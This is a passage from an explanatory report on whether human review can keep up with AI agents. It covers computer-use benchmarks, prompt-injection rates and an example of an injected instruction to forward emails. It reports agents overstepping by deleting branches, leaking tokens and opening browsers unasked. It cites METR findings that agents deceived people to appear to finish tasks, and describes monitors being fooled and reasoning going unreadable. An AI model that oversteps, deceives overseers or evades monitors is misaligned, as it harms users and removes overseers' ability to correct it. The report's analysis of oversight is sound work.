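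Newer agents often send several actions at once. In *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 made an average of 482 tool calls per task in 103 turns. A person who approved each turn would therefore approve nearly five actions at a time, and the later ones might be carried out on a screen that neither the person nor the model had seen yet.

This loop matters for deployment mainly because it works with any program a person can use. A company that lets outside software connect to its service normally offers a programming interface, which is a fixed list of commands. If a bank includes a command for reading a balance but none for sending money, an AI connected through that interface can't send money. But an agent that operates the screen while logged in as the customer sees the customer's own page, including the payment button, so the limits of the programming interface no longer restrict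 what it can reach. The agent is still limited by the login's permissions and by the programs and sites that the machine allows.

Users may not realise that they have given an agent this interface. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of a stray scrollbar and asking it to check the software's dependencies for the cause. He left the computer, and a few minutes later he saw the agent open a window in his ordinary Firefox browser and go to the faulty page. He hadn't told it to use a browser and was fairly sure that it couldn't control one. It then opened Safari and ran a short program that listed the windows on his screen. No harm resulted, but he had allowed the agent to run commands, and on his machine that was enough to let it open and inspect a browser.

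Computer use is also harder to avoid than before. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that Google used to sell computer use as a separate model but has now built it into a general one. Google offers business customers two optional safeguards. One asks the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task if it detects planted instructions.

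### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

The best-known test of these agents was OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks that take a person a median of about two minutes each. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a corrected version, above the human score of 72.4%. But Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* reports, citing Epoch AI, that about 15% of the tasks can be done from the command line without the graphical interface, and about another 30% allow shortcuts through scripts.

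XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, released the much harder OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. It has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, and it runs them on ordinary desktop programs and 31 imitation websites, including a bank and an email service. In one task the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a guideline, find the right amounts among receipts and bank records, recover an employee's details from an old report, and ask the user about an inconsistency. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. (Another AI plays the user and answers questions.)

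Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average credit across all tasks. At launch the best agent, Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. If $B$ is the strict score and $P$ the partial score, the average credit on the tasks that the agent did not complete is

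$$\frac{P-B}{1-B} = \frac{0.548-0.206}{1-0.206} \approx 0.43.$$

So Opus 4.8 typically got almost halfway through the tasks it failed. That may be a useful start for someone who plans to finish the job, but if the agent is left to submit an expense claim unattended, the claim will be wrong.

In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for Astra, without a strict score. This figure is not comparable with the best score of 20.6% from three months earlier. The corresponding partial score at launch was 54.8%, but even that comparison is loose. OpenAI used an August release with changed tasks and grading, reported the best result at any effort setting, and ran only the tasks that work without internet access. There are 82 such tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026).

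Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and Steel.dev's tracker list newer results, including some strict ones. Snorkel is a partner in the project.

| System | Strict | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, all tasks, run by XLANG Lab |
| GPT-6 Astra | None given | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks, run by OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, modified tasks and grading, run by Anthropic |
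| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Top entry on Snorkel's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel's own run, also at maximum effort |

The last two rows list the same model with the same effort setting and kind of tools, but their strict scores differ by 13 points, and the leaderboard includes no explanation. The best strict score has therefore risen by a factor of somewhere between 1.5 and 2.2 since June. Epoch AI charts the strict score, while Steel.dev ranks systems by the partial score because it separates them better. The strict score is more relevant to deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

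Both scores depend on the state at the end of the task. Dong (2026) argues in *OSWorld-Pro* that this hides how agents fail, and splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to show where they go wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

The way an agent carries out a task also affects how easily people can follow its work. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, even though it could also use a screen. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% of its effort this way and roughly the same share on the graphical interface. A supervisor who watched only the screen would miss most of GPT-5.5's work, so they would also need the log of its commands.

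An agent can also complete a task and still cause damage. In XLANG Lab's separate safety checks, one agent uploaded a project that still contained a secret access key. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and ran out of space. OpenAI wrote and ran an internal test itself, using computer tasks selected to provoke such misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%. When OpenAI added an automatic reviewer, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. The reviewer removed most of Sol's failures but only a quarter of those of Astra, the stronger model, which suggests that Astra's failures are mostly of a kind the reviewer also misses.

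### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and the page contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's emails to a certain address. This attack is called prompt injection. A person would see that the instruction isn't from their boss, but a language model receives the user's request and the page's text through the same channel and relies only on learned habits to decide which to obey.

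Each additional type of input an AI system accepts gives attackers another place to plant instructions. An agent that operates a computer through its screen processes everything displayed, including advertisements and images, and a voice assistant picks up whatever is playing in the room. A filter that searches text won't find an instruction that appears only in an image, and a person watching the same screen may not notice it either.

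The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's measurements of how often such attacks work. In November 2025, a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time. The attacker succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with a hundred. Success rates against rival models were as high as 92%.

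If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate for a hundred attempts is far lower, at 63%, so some targets must resist nearly every attempt while others fail early. This is good news for the average user but less so for a company whose set-up is one of the weak ones, since all the company's copies of the system will probably share the weakness.

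The rates have since fallen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2025 figures may come from a harder test, so they shouldn't be compared directly with these. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios with two extra layers of protection, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the rate was 3.7%.

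Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If each scenario is an independent trial, a true rate of up to 2.3% would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time. Real attackers can also study the defences and look for cases the scenarios missed. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If so, a supervisor should assume that an agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limit what it can do when it does.

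### Speech and video have to be heard or watched

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so listening to a conversation takes about twice as long as reading its transcript at 300 words a minute. Transcripts save even more time when a reviewer doesn't know where to look, because she can search a year of them for the word "refund" in seconds. A company with 1,000 voice agents that each talk for eight hours a day produces 8,000 hours of audio daily, and it would need 1,000 people working full time to listen to it all.

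Transcripts solve much of this problem, but they omit tone, hesitation, background noise and the sound of the speaker's voice. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, it observed rare cases in which the model unexpectedly began imitating the user's voice. A transcript would not show this. Video has no real equivalent of a transcript. A second model can describe what happens in a recording, but then the supervisor is checking one model's output by reading another's.

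Live speech also leaves almost no time to check a reply before the user hears it. A company can hold a written reply for a second or a day while someone checks it, but GPT-4o answered speech in about a third of a second on average, according to OpenAI. A monitor can cut off the call, but the caller may already have heard the harmful part.

People can't reliably tell by ear whether a voice is real or AI-generated. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people recordings of real voices and AI copies. Listeners took a copy and the original for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

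The experiment used recordings, and a live call could be easier or harder to judge. The person on the phone can ask an unexpected question, but usually has no warning that the voice might be artificial, while the listeners in the experiment knew that some voices were. The result matters most for oversight where a spoken "yes" counts as approval. If an AI can sound like a manager, an employee can no longer rely on a phone call from her manager to confirm a payment, though a code sent through a separate channel would still work.

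### Does safety training carry over from text?

Developers have done much of their safety training on written requests. A model might have learned to refuse a harmful request partly by its wording, so it might not refuse the same request when somebody speaks it or sends a photograph of it.

The cleanest way to measure whether a model's refusals carry over from text to speech is to give it the same requests in both forms. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o in its 2024 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), using software to turn written test questions into speech. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech. OpenAI concluded that the refusals carry over, which is mostly true, but unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%, an increase of two-fifths. Synthetic speech also makes the test easier because it has no traffic noise or shouting. GPT-4o is now an old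 model, and the gap may be larger or smaller in its successors.

A change of interface can matter more than this. Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model on Gray Swan's general prompt injection test. In the browser scenarios without extra protection, however, its rate was 3.7%, about four times the 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model. A company that chose between them using the general test would have picked the more vulnerable model for unprotected browsing. Developers therefore need to test each combination of model, modality and interface they release, which makes testing take much longer.

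### Data that a reviewer cannot judge by looking

Steinhardt also expected models to train on data that people don't understand as readily as speech and pictures, including molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code and brain scans. He gave two reasons. Pairing such data with language is commercially valuable because it lets users request a change to a protein, for example, in plain English. Developers were also running short of text, while astronomy would soon produce exabytes of data a day (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and genomics about a tenth of an exabyte. He thought a model trained this way might understand genes and stars much better than people do while still struggling with simple physical tasks.

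Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2, a general-purpose model, accurately predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells. Those predictions could be scored because the correct structures were already known, but a new design has no known structure to check against.

A biologist who reads through a genome, which is thousands or millions of letters from an alphabet of four, learns almost nothing about whether it works, whereas a reader who knows no law may still notice that a contract names the wrong company. In *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (2025), King and colleagues used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA in roughly the way that language models are trained on text, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They filtered the candidates by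 computer, had about 300 of them made, and tested in the laboratory whether they could infect bacteria. Sixteen could, but a reader could not tell them from the ones that failed by looking at the sequences.

Reviewers can use cheaper checks than an experiment, but each has a gap. They can compare a design with known answers where any exist. They can ask a second model to predict how the design will behave, but models trained on the same public data may make the same mistakes. They can also screen a sequence for resemblance to known dangerous ones, but this works worst on designs that resemble nothing known, and producing new designs is the reason for having such a model. An experiment shows only what the experimenters thought to test, so testing whether a virus infects one kind of bacterium doesn't reveal everything else the virus might do. If a design could be dangerous, making it to test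 it is also a risk.

Written work about biology is also hard to judge. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had participants use it on research problems, one of which concerned viruses of this kind. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results, in which 13 of the 16 participants on that problem considered the task impossible to complete within 16 hours without the model. Yet graders have given no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic noted "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new a minor variation was. The participants were probably right that the model saved them a great deal of work, but that was little evidence of whether the plan was good.

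Anthropic restricts who can get answers to biology research requests because the outputs are so hard to judge. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers block most biology research requests, and an older model answers them instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. These restrictions guard against misuse but don't help legitimate users recognise a bad design.

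### Robots

Steinhardt expected models to master digital actuators before physical ones, and wasn't sure that they would master physical ones by 2030. Training data are harder to get for physical tasks, because a robot has to perform a movement in real time to learn from it, whereas text already exists in bulk. People are also harder to match at these tasks, because they evolved to deal with the physical world. A robot needs far more skill to compete with people at folding a shirt than a model needs to compete with them at algebra.

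Steinhardt seems to have been right about the order so far, though the gap may be closing sooner than he thought. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". In passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, robots controlled by Fable solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and Anthropic reports better control even on tasks it never explicitly trained the model to do. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable beat the other general models run with the same software, as well as most systems built specifically for robots. If general training carries over to movement like this, the shortage of robot data matters less than Steinhardt assumed. But a video selected by the company and a simulation are thin evidence of that, since simulations leave out physical problems that their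 programmers didn't foresee.

A model can also affect the physical world without a robot. Fable designed three working electronic devices, and a company called Diode helped manufacture them. In such cases a factory does the physical work, and its staff can refuse an order.

Robots are in some ways easier to supervise than software agents. They move slowly enough for people to watch, anyone nearby can understand what they are doing, and a company that wants a thousand of them has to buy a thousand machines. But restoring an earlier version of the model won't repair whatever the robot has broken. An emergency stop that cuts the power is safe for an arm on a workbench, but a drone in the air needs a way to land before it loses power.

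## Whether human review can keep up when the properties combine

An emergency stop helps only if someone notices in time that the robot needs stopping, and an approval prompt helps only if someone reads it. A person with one slow agent can read every prompt. A company with thousands of fast agents working through the night can't hire enough people to do the same. The argument that approving each action therefore stops being effective oversight has four premises:

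1. The number of actions grows as the number of copies times their speed times how long they run.
2. The number of actions one person can review is nearly fixed, and people review less well as the work becomes monotonous.
3. Some of the actions that nobody reviews are serious and irreversible.
4. Nothing else does the work of human review as well.

Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, though the others need some correction too.

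### Two thousand reviewers for a thousand agents

The number of actions a company's agents can take is proportional to the number of copies, their speed and their running time. A company that runs ten times as many copies, each twice as fast, for three times as long would get 60 times as many actions if its agents never had to wait for tools or experiments. They do have to wait, so 60 is an upper limit. Anthropic's internal monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. At two minutes each, people would have needed 33 million hours to review them, which is a month's work for about 200,000 people.

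Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, or 60,000 actions an hour in total. If a review takes two minutes, one person can do 30 an hour, so the company would need 2,000 reviewers on duty at any time to review every action. To cover all 168 hours of the week with people who each work 40 hours, it would have to employ 8,400.

It could instead review only the irreversible actions. If these make up 0.8% of the total, the share Anthropic found among its customers' agents, there are 480 an hour, and 16 reviewers can handle them. But something has to identify these actions first. If an automatic filter does this and wrongly flags 2% of the other actions, it adds about 1,190 false alarms an hour, which take another 40 reviewers. If it misses 5% of the irreversible actions, 24 an hour go ahead without review.

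In general, if $N$ agents each take $a$ actions an hour, a share $q$ of them irreversible, and the filter misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{reviewers} = N a t\,\big[q(1-m) + (1-q)f\big], \qquad \text{missed per hour} = N a q m,$$

where $t$ is the length of a review in hours.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real filter, which decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action without asking the user. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Those cases were unauthorised actions, many of them reversible, so putting the rates into the example shows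 only how the trade-off works:

| Filter | Wrongly flags | Misses | Reviewers on duty | Missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, people review everything | – | – | 2,000 | 0 |
| Assumed in the example | 2% | 5% | 55 | 24 |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 184 | 32 |
| Anthropic's two stages together | 0.4% | 17% | 21 | 82 |

Adding the second stage cuts the staff needed by almost nine-tenths but lets through about two and a half times as many bad actions. With only 52 cases, the full filter's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

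In practice, Claude Code needs fewer human decisions than this because a blocked action doesn't always go to a person. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds a safer way to continue, though it sometimes asks the user for permission. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

The zero in the table's first row depends on reviewers catching every bad action they see, which is the least realistic part of the example.

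### What people catch when they approve one action after another

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer in the example would reach the 50th prompt after an hour and forty minutes. If the company's 2,000 employees then reviewed as poorly as the testers, they would approve about 95% of the dangerous actions for most of their shift, far more than any filter in the table would.

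The experiment probably makes people look worse than they are on their own work. The testers weren't risking projects of their own, and Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. But its records of real use also suggest that people give permission prompts little scrutiny. Users approve 97% of these prompts, which alone proves little because most requests are harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because it is dangerous, but they have at least considered it. 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

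*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this "approval fatigue" to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what it is doing. When the system fails, the operator is poorly prepared to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires, including attention, judgment and knowledge of the subject. The evidence for fatigue within a session is good. The evidence that people who supervise agents permanently lose skills is weaker, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' descriptions of their own experience. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines.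 Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent's user has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out, and that agents are improving too quickly for users to form stable habits.

They also describe how tired reviewers could make later models worse. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim. Nobody has measured this effect in agents' approval prompts, but OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update came about in a similar way.

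### A company where agents came to write most of the code

Approving a command takes seconds. Programmers also review each other's finished work as pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, active developers were each producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company marked about 90% of these as written by AI.

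| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers responded mostly by approving without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. By a rough calculation, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

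This fits the idea that each person has a fixed amount of careful attention to give, but a programmer can surely manage more than three commented reviews a month. The figures reflect how much care people took when they had other work to do and an automatic reviewer had usually reviewed the work first. A company that made review someone's main job, and rewarded it, might get considerably more.

Code quality did not visibly suffer with less human review. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues also describe the pull request acceptance rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. They treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures would miss many defects, outages and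 code that is hard to maintain. The company also chose which work to label as AI-written, and the label may favour safer changes.

Evidence from other programmers is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code of 224 organisations that work on AI and found that human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines than before, on both AI-written and other changes. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person together with an AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by people. So reviewers don't always pay less attention to an agent's work, and may pay more when the change is complicated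 or the agent is unfamiliar.

### Half a million lines and one engineer

The conversion of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is a more extreme case. Jarred Sumner, who co-founded Bun and now works at Anthropic, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he ran 64 copies of Claude in parallel, which rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, or three lines a second. Nothing compiled at first, and Claude took roughly another 12 hours to fix about 1,600 errors.

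The finished change added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Spending ten seconds on each would take one person nearly 70 working weeks. In an account quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner says he spent most of the project's 11 days watching the agents' workflows and reading some of their output. When he found a fault, he had Claude change the procedure that was producing it. Two AI reviewers checked each commit for faults, and a test suite with a million assertions checked whether the new program behaved like the old one.

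Human judgment still mattered a great deal, but Sumner applied it to the procedure, so one correction could improve thousands of later lines. The method relied on a working original and a million automatic checks. Few jobs come with both, and someone who asks agents to design a new payment system has neither. Passing tests also wouldn't show what the agents did along the way, such as whether one had copied a password to an outside server.

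### Serious actions that nobody reviewed

The third premise is only that some unreviewed actions do lasting harm, and the incidents in Anthropic's log are enough to establish this. Anthropic's agents have deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a long session that the filter interrupted, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips.

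How often this happens is much less certain. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% in those that used the automatic filter. Users who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work, which could explain some of the difference. Because all the sessions had been flagged, the rates are weak evidence about ordinary ones, but they show that manual approval didn't always prevent serious harm.

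The most worrying unreviewed activity would be work that nobody knew was happening. METR's first Frontier Risk Report examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these models could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that works without people knowing about it or allowing it, and might have had reason to do so. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no egregious action that an agent took to gain lasting power.

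The number of irreversible actions also depends on what people allow. An agent that works on a copy of a database can't destroy the original, even if nobody reviews its actions. The third premise is true of agents as companies now run them, but a company can reduce the number of irreversible actions by changing permissions and keeping backups.

### What could do the reviewer's job

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that control ever depended on watching every step. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe having a person review each decision as one extreme form of oversight. It removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a competitor with a less safe product wins. They would borrow from other kinds of engineering instead:

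- Auditors assess the system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- Each agent gets only the access that its task requires, a rule known in computer security as least privilege.
- Designers make actions reversible wherever they can.

Several of these methods work however fast the agent is. A limit on access takes no longer to enforce on the millionth action than on the first. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that employers have always delegated work to people they can't constantly watch, and that many of their techniques will work on agents too, some of them better. For example, a company can record everything its agents do, which it normally can't do with employees.

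Selective review also makes better use of the remaining reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing it all to the user, so they can judge related steps together. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, rotate between tasks, and not benefit from approving the work.

Better displays also help, but the gain is small relative to the problem. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built an interface that shows an agent's work as timelines and separate feeds, and asked eight people questions about what agents had done. Participants took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with the new interface, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing one. Without one score of 50%, the existing interface's average would have been about 84%. If the same time saving applied to the 1,000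 agents in the example, the company would need about 1,240 reviewers instead of 2,000.

To answer the questions, people had to find particular information, and they had guidance on where to look. Noticing an error that nobody has pointed out is harder. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long records. An interface designed to help people find errors can raise their confidence more than their accuracy, according to research that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews. Supervisors who become more confident without becoming more accurate may check less.

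The main rival to human review is another AI. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, compared with the testers' 13.6%, and it did as well at the end of a session as at the start. Automatic checking can also be cheap. In a small test by Zhao and colleagues, an AI manager that audited agents' work used no more than 1% of the tokens, and one audit raised the share of tasks that a mid-sized model completed from 44% to 78%. (It checked whether the agent had produced the right files, which is much easier than judging whether an action was safe.)

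Anthropic's figures suggest that having both a person and a filter check everything is only slightly safer than using the filter alone. The filter missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the filter alone. The testers did worse on the commands the filter missed than on the rest, presumably because some commands look harmless to both people and the filter.

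So the fourth premise is false for routine commands, at least when the alternative is the review people actually give. But Anthropic admits that its filter is "arguably a regression" for someone who was checking each action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Where AI monitors fail

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified an action's dangerous effect, such as deleting something, but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. One user had said "Clean up the PR", which left unclear whether the agent could overwrite the shared history of the code. A monitor from another company would have no more information about what the user meant. The user does know, which is probably the best reason to keep asking people about actions with large effects.

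Monitors may also share the agent's blind spots, as copies of one model and even models from different companies often do. The filter that Anthropic tested on its 52 real cases used a version of Claude to check agents that were also Claude. If both misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, the filter will allow actions that it should block.

An AI system may also try to evade review deliberately. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work to test what the filter missed. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the filter. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted. But a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort.

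Unlike the models of early 2026, the researcher could plan in private. METR says the monitors would have caught the scheme almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. The most capable models at all four companies had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and the companies said they hadn't deliberately trained that reasoning to look readable. METR concluded that monitoring the reasoning was likely to work.

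Models' reasoning may not stay readable, because its readability depends on how companies built and trained a particular generation of models. METR did this work before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A developer could build models that do more of their thinking without words, or train on the reasoning in ways that teach a model to leave things out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's written reasoning didn't reflect what had driven its actions. Each new generation therefore needs to be tested to see whether its reasoning can still be trusted.

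Anthropic's filter for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's reasoning or explanations, because these could lead it to a bad decision. It therefore complements a monitor that does read the reasoning. The filter may block a command when the agent's reasoning doesn't reveal its purpose, and the monitor may detect the purpose of an agent whose commands look innocent. Neither would catch an agent that managed to keep signs of its purpose out of both its reasoning and its commands.

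Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on their expectation that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI assistance, which they say makes control much more tractable. METR expects rogue deployments that are harder to shut down to become "substantially more plausible" within months. Both could be right for a while, because a determined company may still be able to remove a rogue deployment that is hard to shut down. But if agents became much better at deception than the systems that check them, a circuit breaker or an access limit would be more dependable than a monitor's judgment.

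### The conclusion that survives

The argument holds against requiring a person to approve every action, but not against human oversight in general. Such approval isn't effective for a large group of agents, and it may not be effective for a single busy one, since the testers' attention collapsed after about 50 prompts. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that rules requiring "human oversight" may define it only vaguely. A company could then comply by having people approve thousands of actions without thinking about them.

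People can still choose what an agent may access, judge its plan, make the few decisions that depend on what they want, and investigate when something looks wrong. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) adds that they can do this only if builders deliberately give them the means. One example is a monitor that finds the important choices an agent made without telling its user and points to the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) provides a test of this ability.

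A harder problem, even in a well-designed arrangement, is that the number of missed actions grows in proportion to the number of agents if the miss rate stays the same. If the company in the example went from 1,000 agents to 10,000, its assumed filter would miss 240 irreversible actions an hour instead of 24. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help, because the missed actions never reach them. To stay at 24, the company would have to cut the filter's miss rate from 5% to 0.5% or, often more easily, change permissions so that only a tenth as many actions are irreversible.

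The company also has to measure its filter's miss rate. Reading unflagged actions at random is slow. With 24 misses among some 58,000 unflagged actions an hour, a full-time auditor who read 30 an hour would find about one miss every two weeks, and in that time the filter would miss roughly 8,000 more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to test whether human reviewers notice them, and the same method works for a filter. With 500 planted cases, the company could measure a 5% miss rate to within about two percentage points.

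Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones, however. Anthropic's full filter missed 5.7% of artificial data thefts and 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped. A company that tested only with invented attacks could therefore underestimate its filter's miss rate by a factor of three. The company's own past incidents are probably the most useful test cases, but it will have them only if someone investigated and recorded them.

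## How tests and deployment rules take these properties into account

European rules mention most of the properties that make agents hard to supervise, usually in a list of things to consider. But they set no maximum miss rate for a filter and no limit on how many agents a company may run per supervisor. A model normally comes under the strictest rules because of the amount of computation used to train it, which stays the same no matter how fast, how long or in how many copies the model later runs.

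### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, about 32 times as much as GPT-3.

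Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, but it doesn't measure how people run it. A company could go from running ten copies of a model to running a million without getting any closer to the training-computation threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware in October 2025 to perform about $10^{25}$ operations a day running its models.

The Commission can consider more than training when it decides for itself whether a model poses systemic risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, summarises the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's input and output modalities, its "level of autonomy and scalability", its tools, and its number of users. According to the AI Act Service Desk, autonomy or tool use can be decisive, and *Recital 110* also lists both among the influences on systemic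 risk. The criteria do not include speed, and scalability is the closest they come to the number of copies.

The Act classifies a model as either in the group or outside it. A provider whose model is in the group must assess and reduce the model's risks, but the Act has no higher group for a model that runs ten times as long or in a thousand times as many copies.

### A right to override, postponed to 2027

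Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires that people be able to disregard or override these systems' output. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

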